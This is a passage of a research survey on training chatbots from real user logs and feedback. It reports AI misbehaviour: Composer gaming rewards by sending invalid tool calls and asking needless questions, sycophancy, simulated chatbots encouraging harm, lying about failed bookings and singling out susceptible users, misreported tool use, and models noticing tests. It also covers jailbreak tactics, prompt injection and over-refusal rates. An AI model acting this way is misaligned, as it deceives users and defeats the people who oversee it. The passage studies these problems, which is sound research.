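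Training raises a token's probability if the follow-up makes that token more likely (positive Aᵢ) and lowers it if the follow-up makes the token less likely (negative Aᵢ).

In one example, a user wants to know whether water is wet and asks for YES or NO. The chatbot replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation:

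| Token in the reply | Without the follow-up | With the follow-up | Aᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The comma's probability falls the most, because that is where the reply went past the single word the user wanted. "Water is" remains a natural continuation after the comma, so the probabilities of those tokens change little. "YES" becomes slightly more likely. A reward model would give the whole reply a single score, without showing which part was wrong.

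If the next message is unrelated to the reply, the two sets of probabilities should be almost the same. When Kleine Buening and colleagues followed a draft email with a question about 27 times 4, the differences were close to zero. The method therefore has some protection against the many follow-ups that contain no feedback.

The paper also offers a theoretical justification for the method. If users and models behaved in certain idealised ways, the average difference for a whole reply would equal the user's hidden satisfaction minus a normalising term. But the normalising term also depends on the reply, so a larger average difference would not necessarily mean a more satisfied user. The experiments are better evidence that the method works.

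For the main experiment, they used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a part of WildChat that other researchers had selected because users expressed dissatisfaction or asked for revisions. These yielded about 50,000 replies with follow-ups. The scores before and after training were:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval (following instructions) | Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
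|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, supervised fine-tuning only | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after preference training | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B improved by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, but most other gains were small. The only clear regression was Qwen3-4B's 1.2-point drop on mathematics and coding. When trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead of selected ones, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost 0.6 points on mathematics and coding. Self-distillation therefore still benefits from filtering, though it needs filtering much less than RLHI does.

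Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged replies lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains can't have come from copying those replies. Users' reactions were therefore useful even though the old replies themselves were bad examples for a newer model.

A separate experiment suggests why a reaction to a particular reply may teach a model more than an ideal answer would. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on mathematics problems. In one version they gave it a correct solution, and in another they gave it step-by-step comments on its own solution. Average accuracy reached 30.6% with the correct solution and 35.8% with the comments. The correct solution lowered the probability of many tokens that were already right, only because it used different wording. The test had only 30 problems, and the comments came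 from a larger language model, whereas few real users go through a reply line by line.

### Which reply was the user reacting to?

Anyone who trains a new model on an old log faces an awkward choice. The developer can keep the original replies, so that each complaint matches the reply it was about, but then the data are off-policy: they show another model's mistakes. Or the new model can write its own replies, and the complaints may no longer apply. The experiments dealt with this problem in different ways:

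| Experiment | Who wrote the follow-ups | Which replies it used |
|---|---|---|
| RLHI on WildChat | Real users | New replies from Llama |
| RLHI on mathematics | Simulated users | Recorded incorrect solutions |
| WildReward's training data | Real users | Original replies |
| Self-distillation, table above | Real users | Original replies |
| Self-distillation for individual users | Simulated users | The trained model's own replies |
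| Liu, Zhang and Choi | Real users | New replies from GPT-4o-mini |

This mismatch probably causes some of the bad pairs that RLHI's filter removes. It may also mean that these experiments underestimate how much a company could learn from its own chatbot's users, who react to the model it is training.

Only one row of the table has follow-ups that respond to the trained model's own replies, and its users were simulated. Kleine Buening and colleagues had Qwen3-8B play a user who liked short, casual answers suitable for beginners. The trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% of the time after 200. But they instructed the simulated user to comment only on its stated preference, and Qwen3-8B also judged the results. Real people are much less consistent, so a model would probably take longer to learn from them.

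### When using the complaint makes the model worse

Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether the content of a complaint is useful beyond showing that the user was unhappy. They took requests whose replies had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice, once given only the request and once also given the old reply and the complaint. They also had it answer a random set of requests, then fine-tuned two older open models on 20,000 conversations of each kind.

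They tested the models on MT-Bench and on 500 questions from WildBench, a harder test made from real users' requests. The results for the WildChat data were:

| Training data | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, new replies | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
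| Requests that drew complaints, complaint used | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three training sets, the one that used the complaint gave both models their best MT-Bench score and their worst WildBench score. With LMSYS-Chat-1M data, using the complaint helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again hurt both models on WildBench. In every case, random requests worked at least as well on WildBench as requests that had drawn complaints.

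Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that WildBench's questions are clear and detailed, so a model that has learned to guess unspoken wishes may follow the questions less closely. This seems plausible. A user might ask for an explanation of gravity and then complain that it contains no examples from cooking. A reply that satisfies the complaint will include cooking, but the training example pairs that reply with the original request, which never mentioned cooking. The model could learn to add things nobody asked for.

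Their comparison of the replies supports this. A reward model rated the reply that used the complaint higher just 9% of the time when it was given only the original WildChat request, and 44% of the time when it was also given the complaint. GPT-4o-mini had evidently responded to the complaints, but even then its replies did not beat those it wrote from the request alone. This may be partly because GPT-4o-mini was much better than the models in the logs, so it avoided many of their mistakes without help.

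This result doesn't necessarily contradict RLHI. Jin and colleagues filtered out bad revisions, and their model also learned from the rejected replies instead of only imitating the preferred ones. The user profile may also matter. If a liking for cooking analogies is in the profile, the model can learn to use them for that user and not for everyone.

Li and colleagues split each follow-up into separate points. In Peng and colleagues' dataset, 19.4% of the points were fixes that any good reply would need, such as correcting a fact. Another 42.9% were optional preferences, and 37.7% gave no usable direction, even though the dataset already excluded neutral messages. Li and colleagues' method uses self-distillation to make the fixes part of the model's normal behaviour, and a second component to decide when an optional preference applies.

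The 14-billion-parameter model Ministral3 improved by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on 15,000 of these real examples. When the team trained on the optional preferences in the same way as the fixes, the scores were about 2 points lower on both tests. Li and colleagues also retested ordinary self-distillation on two models, using simulated feedback. It raised one model's average score from 49.2 to 49.6 and lowered the other's from 49.8 to 48.7, while their own method raised both, to 55.9 and 53.2. A model therefore seems to miss much of what it could learn from follow-ups when its training treats every complaint as a general rule.

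### Praise for the wrong replies

Some users want things a chatbot should not provide, and their feedback rewards bad behaviour. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. In the examples they read, users tended to praise the chatbot for going along with an improper request. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many users were attempting a jailbreak and used praise to encourage the model to continue. WildChat's praised requests were also slightly higher in quality than average, so plenty of its praise was probably sincere.

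Complaints about refusals cause the opposite problem. Peng and colleagues found 572 cases in which a user had complained about a justified refusal, and corrected their labels. Although these cases made up only 0.3% of the dataset, correcting them raised the share of test cases in which the smaller WildReward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. The paper doesn't emphasise that the correction also made the model worse on harmless requests, where its preference for a helpful answer over a refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

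Self-distillation has no such check. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish honest feedback from attempts to manipulate the model, and they suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the follow-up. Without such principles, a complaint about a refusal makes refusing less likely in the same way that "I said YES or NO only" makes the comma less likely.

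## What happens when a chatbot is trained continuously on its own users?

When a company keeps training a chatbot on data from its current users and releases each new version to them, each version affects the data for the next. If users reward a slightly flattering chatbot, for example, the next version will flatter them more, and the company will collect even more reactions to flattery. WildChat's conversations, by contrast, stay the same however many models developers train on them.

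Unlike an archived log, live data are on-policy, meaning that users react to the same version of the model that the company is training. But live training also lets the model influence its own feedback, because it can flatter or mislead users into giving better ratings, whereas the ratings in an archived log are already fixed.

### Tay and BlenderBot 3

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that based its replies on its interactions with people there. Tay soon posted offensive tweets, which Microsoft blamed on trolls, and the company shut it down after 16 hours.

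Meta was more cautious with BlenderBot 3. It planned to retrain the model in large batches instead of updating it during conversations, which left time to filter the data. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that the chatbot was put on a public website because data from paid workers may not reflect what real users are interested in. Users could give any reply a thumbs up or down, and choose a reason for a thumbs down.

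The data needed a lot of filtering. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They classed 26% as adversarial, meaning that a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages in the conversation. Paid workers rated 83% of the chatbot's messages as good, but only 66% of the users' messages. When the team added all the users' messages to the training data of a small version of the model, its replies got worse.

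Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also unreliable. Workers judged 90% of the replies that users had liked to be good, but they said the same of 53% of the replies that users had marked as nonsensical. A reward model trained on users' ratings matched the workers' verdicts 80.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% for one trained on about a quarter as many ratings from workers. The test favours the workers' ratings, since workers also supplied the correct answers. The best result, 89.2%, came from combining both sources after removing users whose ratings looked untrustworthy. The improved chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, gave good replies 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%, so the deployment was useful once Meta had paid people to check part of the data.

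Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to filter out trolls. They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using labels from simulated users. When half of these users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the error rate rose from 4% to 31%. Removing individual suspicious labels reduced it to 19%, and also removing everything from users with too many suspicious labels reduced it to 12%. But this combined filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28% against trolls who submitted only unsafe messages and labelled them all safe.

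Current models are still vulnerable to manipulation through user feedback. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a few hundred pieces of feedback from someone with ordinary user access can measurably change a model's behaviour.

### Cursor's live training

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models, and it retrains some of them several times a day. It started with Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the probability of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

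0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when a suggestion has less than a 25% chance of being accepted.

The training method estimates how a small change to the model would affect its average reward, and the estimate is valid only if it is based on suggestions from the current version. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new version and collect new reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer bad ones to ignore.

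In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described a similar system that Cursor uses to train Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, and tests the new version for serious regressions before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours.

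Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, which works well because a computer is fairly easy to simulate. But Composer also works with a person who gives it instructions and objects to bad results. Jackson and colleagues argue that this person is much harder to simulate than the computer, and that using a model to play the user would introduce errors. Training on real users' reactions avoids those errors, but the reactions are so noisy that each update needs a large batch of them.

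Cursor measured the benefit with A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product and compare the results. With live training, Composer 1.5's edits remained in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Faster responses may account for some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

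Live training has not replaced simulation. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained the next version of Composer by reinforcement learning on a large set of tasks in simulated coding environments. Cursor has since released Composer 2.5 (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*), so the A/B results are for an older model.

### How Composer gamed its rewards

A model can earn a high reward without doing what its developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor found two cases in Composer's live training.

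The first involved tool calls, the structured commands that Composer sends to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward it might otherwise have received. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

In the other case, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Asking for clarification is right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never discouraged asking too much. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring data and changed the reward function.

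In both cases, Composer did better by avoiding the task than by trying and failing. Tab has a similar incentive by design, because an editor should often suggest nothing, but a programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug expects it to try.

### OpenAI's flattering update

Users may also reward behaviour that is bad for them. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

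The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. But it called this an early assessment, and the update had also changed the model's use of memory and newer data. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the ratings, so how much they contributed to the sycophancy is unknown.

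Before the release, the model had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company released the model because of the users' positive reactions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

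### Training on heart reactions

An experiment at Meta gives clearer evidence of what happens when a company trains a chatbot on approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can add to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, then combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on hearts, and tested each on at least a million real prompts:

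| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, so the 28% gain means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The models became more cheerful, which many users may have liked. But people often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

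The effect of the feedback is much clearer here than in OpenAI's case because nothing else changed between the versions. Giving hearts a smaller weight kept most of the helpfulness and avoided the repeated goodbyes, so developers can limit the damage if they measure it.

### Manipulating susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot would learn to manipulate people for better ratings. They simulated the users because experimenting on real ones would be costly and possibly unethical. In each round, the chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talked to these users, another model generated their feedback, and the team trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations. The retrained chatbot then started another round, as it would in live training.

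The experiment had four settings, and harmful behaviour emerged in all of them within a few rounds:

- Users described a harmful urge, such as drug use, and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their knowledge. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful and gave better feedback later if they did. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
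- Users asked political questions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

In the first setting, the team also made only some of the users susceptible. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background and behaved properly with everyone else. This still happened when those details did not describe them as gullible. Such behaviour would barely change an average over all users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect it.

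Two remedies had limited success. Adding conventional safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. The team also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead.

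Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results don't show how many real people would reward it. They concede that the setting with unsure users is unrealistic. But the 2% result means that the danger exists even if most people aren't susceptible. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) similarly reports that models trained to win over simulated customers, voters and social media audiences behaved worse as they became more persuasive. No comparable experiment has trained a model to manipulate real users.

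### Do real users expose gaming sooner?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more chances to hack its rewards, but argue that the hacking is also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, cheating just produces a higher score. Real programmers need working code and complain when they don't get it, and each complaint helps Cursor find the fault in its rewards.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a recommendation system for the video app Kuaishou, similarly argues that real feedback is harder to game than a reward model's predictions. Its A/B test had mixed results on time in the app and follows, neither of which measures gaming directly. Training on real feedback increased time in the app by 0.299%, compared with 0.269% for training on a reward model, but increased follows by only 2.0%, compared with 7.3%.

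Cursor's own examples offer only partial support. Cursor discovered the unnecessary questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and a developer can monitor a simulation too. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, for example, Cursor noticed while training Composer 2 in simulated environments that the model had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and Cursor sometimes added new rewards to correct such behaviour.

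GPT-4o is evidence for both sides. Users in the small A/B test helped persuade OpenAI to release a bad model, but the problem became clear within about two days of the full release. Real users are probably good at exposing failures they notice and dislike, such as code that doesn't run, but they are much less likely to report flattery they enjoy or a lie they believe. If a chatbot manipulates only a small share of its users, such as 2%, the rest can't report the manipulation because they never experience it.

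### Approval, engagement and benefit

Unlike most chatbot companies, Cursor can see whether people keep what its model produces. A programmer who keeps an edit has usually had a chance to run the code, so a lasting edit is better evidence of benefit than a thumbs up given on first reading. But people can keep faulty code without noticing, and a model can raise the share of its edits that are kept by attempting only easy ones. Most conversations leave no such evidence. A chatbot company rarely finds out whether someone followed its chatbot's advice about a relationship, let alone whether they were glad they did.

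Ratings and hearts measure immediate approval, which can conflict with what is good for the user. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this received more thumbs up than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and a risky conversation doesn't always cause harm. But a company that trained on these ratings would reward some conversations that users later regretted, and many people with regrets never return to the chat to say so.

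Engagement, such as time spent or return visits, covers a longer period than a rating, but people may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because they have become dependent on it. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies were more likely to be active a week or two later. This is evidence that hearts predict engagement, but not that either one measures benefit to users.

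Cursor expects its feedback to become rarer and more informative as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. These judgements should better reflect how much users benefit, but they will also arrive more slowly. Users currently respond to most of Composer's edits within an hour, which helps make a five-hour cycle possible.

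## Do logs make chatbots more robust to hostile and unexpected use?

A robust chatbot behaves acceptably even when users try to misuse it or make requests its developers didn't expect. Zhao and colleagues thought real conversations would help developers build such chatbots, but they tested WildLlama only on ordinary questions. Other researchers have since used logs to train moderation tools, teach models to refuse disguised harmful requests, and test models before release.

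### How much hostile use the logs contain

Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool, which looks for sexual, violent, hateful and similar content, on six datasets:

| Dataset | User messages flagged | Chatbot replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Dolly | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| OpenAssistant | 0.53% | 0.45% |
| ShareGPT | 0.16% | 0.28% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (sample of 1,000) | 3.08% | 4.12% |
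| WildChat | 6.05% | 5.18% |

The two logs that recorded every conversation contain far more toxic messages than the written and generated datasets. ShareGPT is also a real log, but it contains fewer toxic messages than OpenAssistant, presumably because people rarely publish toxic conversations.

These percentages are rough, because classifiers flag different messages as toxic. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, flagged 8.12% of WildChat's user messages, but both tools flagged only 3.73%. The researchers read messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic. Each tool therefore misses many toxic messages, and the true share is probably higher than 6.05%.

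WildChat's toxic messages are also mostly of one type. Sexual content accounts for 88.5% of those that OpenAI's tool flagged, partly because an anonymous service attracts it. For other types, the rates for volunteers and real users were much closer. The tool flagged harassment in 0.70% of WildChat's turns and 0.46% of OpenAssistant's, and self-harm in 0.05% and 0.04%. WildChat's main advantage for self-harm is its size, which gives it about 1,300 examples, compared with about 40 in OpenAssistant.

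### Copied jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a request worded to make a chatbot produce something it was trained to refuse. Many of WildChat's users pasted in jailbreaks that were circulating online. Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 uses of the seven most common ones. One of them appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users.

The team counted a jailbreak as successful if either classifier flagged the reply, and the success rates of the seven texts ranged from 16% to 71%. This measure is crude because a toxic-language classifier could easily miss calm instructions for something dangerous.

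Success also depends on the version of the model. In April and May 2023, the tools flagged a larger share of replies than of user messages. After OpenAI updated its models on June 27, the share of flagged replies fell sharply and kept falling. A success rate averaged over the whole year is therefore a poor guide to whether a text would work on a current model.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tests whether jailbreak detectors keep working as attacks and ordinary requests change. It takes dated jailbreaks mainly from archived copies of a website that listed them, and uses WildChat as a source of harmless requests. The paper wrongly describes WildChat as containing only harmless conversations. If any jailbreaks remain among the WildChat requests, a detector that correctly flags them would be marked wrong.

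### Training moderation tools on real requests

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether moderation tools can recognise toxic requests to a chatbot. It used opening messages that people sent to the Vicuna website between March 30 and April 12, 2023. An automatic tool set aside messages that were very unlikely to be toxic, and four researchers labelled the rest. The dataset has 10,166 messages, of which 7.1% are toxic.

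Existing tools missed most of the toxic messages. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7% of them and Perspective, another widely used tool, caught 2.7%. Most of the messages they did flag were toxic. Lin and colleagues blame the older training data, much of which came from social media. People there tend to state their views directly, while a toxic request to a chatbot may look like a friendly question.

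They then trained the same small model on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are really toxic, and recall is the share of toxic messages that the model flags. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (machine-generated text) | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 80.0% |
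| Six older datasets combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 | 5.1% |
| ConvAbuse (abuse in conversations with AI) | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 32.3% |
| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 83.5% |

Training on ToxicChat clearly worked best. A model trained on ToxiGen caught nearly as many jailbreaks, but about four in five of its detections were false positives. Including the chatbot's reply with the request in the input raised F1 only to 72.6.

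Some of ToxicChat's advantage must come from the close match between its training and test messages. Both came from the same website in the same two weeks, and the same four people labeled them. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on social media posts, but it had no training set of chatbot requests written by hired testers or generated by a model, so it is not strong evidence against using those.

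*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (July 2026) tested detectors for attacks that build up over several messages. Two detectors developed on synthetic conversations did worse than chance at telling human-written attacks from harmless ShareGPT conversations. This gives some reason for caution about synthetic data, but the attacks and the harmless conversations came from different datasets, so unrelated differences between them may have misled the detectors. The experiment also doesn't show that logs would have worked better.

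*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) and *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) both still test moderation models on ToxicChat, alongside several sets of test prompts that don't come from logs. ToxicChat gives these tests some real requests, but people typed them to an early chatbot in the spring of 2023.

### Training models to refuse disguised requests

A developer can also train the chatbot itself to resist jailbreaks. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a synthetic dataset for this purpose, WildJailbreak, which uses attack methods found in logs.

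The researchers started with flagged conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and kept about 16,850 requests that got a harmful answer from a lightly protected model. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics for getting round a chatbot's training. They then used GPT-4 to search the rest for these and new tactics, and found 5,688 distinct ones.

WildJailbreak has 262,000 requests with replies, all written by language models. Some of the requests are plainly harmful. Others are harmful requests that a model has disguised using several tactics found in the logs. The rest are harmless but sound harmful or look like jailbreaks, and are included so that the chatbot doesn't learn to refuse every request that looks suspicious. The logged replies would have been poor examples because the chatbot often complied with harmful requests, and users sometimes praised it for doing so.

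The team fine-tuned copies of Llama-2 7B on 300,000 general examples plus different safety data. The table shows how often each copy complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones, so lower numbers are better:

| Safety data added | Complied: plain harmful requests | Complied: known jailbreak texts | Complied: disguised harmful requests | Refused: harmless but sounds harmful | Refused: harmless but looks like a jailbreak |
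|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Existing public safety data | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| WildJailbreak, plain requests only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful requests only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| WildJailbreak, all types | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |

The full dataset made the model much safer with almost no increase in needless refusals, and its scores on general tests barely fell. Without the harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

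The drop from 71.0% to 1.7% on disguised requests overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers generated the test requests in the same way as the training data. The known jailbreak texts are a fairer test, and compliance on them fell from 66.0% to 14.0%. Training on plain requests, which the team generated without logs, reduced it only to 43.7%. Training on disguised requests therefore seems to matter a great deal. But the team didn't try disguising requests with model-generated tactics, so it is unclear whether the tactics had to come from logs.

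Training on the existing public safety data, which included HH-RLHF, made the model comply with plain harmful requests more often than training on no safety data. The researchers suspect that the replies in the data caused this, because the preferred reply in a pair may still be a bad one to imitate. This comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether hired testers write worse attacks than real users.

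### Attacks from testers and from models

In the same paper, GPT-4 found an average of 6.3 tactics in each logged jailbreak, compared with 1.8 in each HH-RLHF request and 4.6 in each attack from PAIR, a method in which a language model repeatedly revises its own attacks. The logs also contained far more distinct tactics overall, but the researchers examined 16,854 logged requests and only 400 to 500 from each of the others. They had also filtered the logged requests for ones that worked. A collection of 666 known jailbreak texts averaged 6.6 tactics per text, slightly more than the logs, which makes sense if many users copy such texts.

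The logged tactics mainly helped the team find a greater variety of attacks. When the team used them to generate new attacks on GPT-4, it found at least one that worked for 79.9% of harmful requests, compared with 78.6% for PAIR. When the goal was to find up to five different attacks within 30 attempts, the average success rate was 60.1% with the logged tactics and 44.9% with PAIR.

Generated attacks have become more important since then. *NodeSyn* (2026) reports that structured synthetic test prompts led to more unsafe replies than prompts written by people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak tests written by attacker models. Half of the tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. OpenAI also used an automated attacker in training to help Astra resist prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains hidden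 instructions for the model. The share of these attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Logs from 2023 would have helped little with this, because plain chat windows had no agents for a malicious web page to hijack.

OpenAI still uses real failures. For a model that worked for long periods without supervision, it built tests from incidents during internal use and found that improving the model's performance on them led to safer behaviour in deployment. OpenAI rebuilt other safeguards at the same time, so the tests may not account for all of the improvement.

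### Testing on difficult real tasks

Most unexpected requests aren't hostile. A user may simply set more conditions than a test designer would have thought of. The benchmark *WildBench* (2024) consists of varied and difficult tasks selected from the WildChat conversations that Zhao and colleagues had held back. Its developers reviewed every task by hand. Many tasks combine several constraints or need specialised knowledge. The AlpacaEval benchmark, by contrast, includes about 20 requests for recipes.

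Choosing hard tasks makes it easier to tell good models apart. But ordinary users also ask plenty of easy questions, so a model's failure rate on WildBench is not an estimate of how often it fails them.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to estimate that rate in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They work at OpenAI, so they could use recent ChatGPT conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve models. They took a random sample, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. The team used the share of bad replies as a forecast of the new model's rate after release, which they could then compare with the actual rate.

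The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and several releases of GPT-5 models. When the rate of prohibited content changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts did so in 7. Those difficult prompts also came from real conversations, in which earlier models had misbehaved, so the comparison shows the advantage of a random sample over a selection of hard cases, rather than of real prompts over invented ones.

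The forecasts were less impressive when compared with simply assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations gave the better estimate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error was no lower. It did better where the rate had changed by at least half, giving the closer estimate in 8 of 11 categories.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. If the replay had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Using conversations with an older model caused less error.

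### Can the model tell that it is a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from tests or from real use. It labelled 5.38% of the real conversations and 5.12% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those in each group of conventional tests.

Some of those tests were mathematics competition problems, where it hardly matters if a model detects that it is being tested. The tests for deceptive scheming are more worrying, because in 26.8% of them GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that someone might be testing its behaviour, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones.

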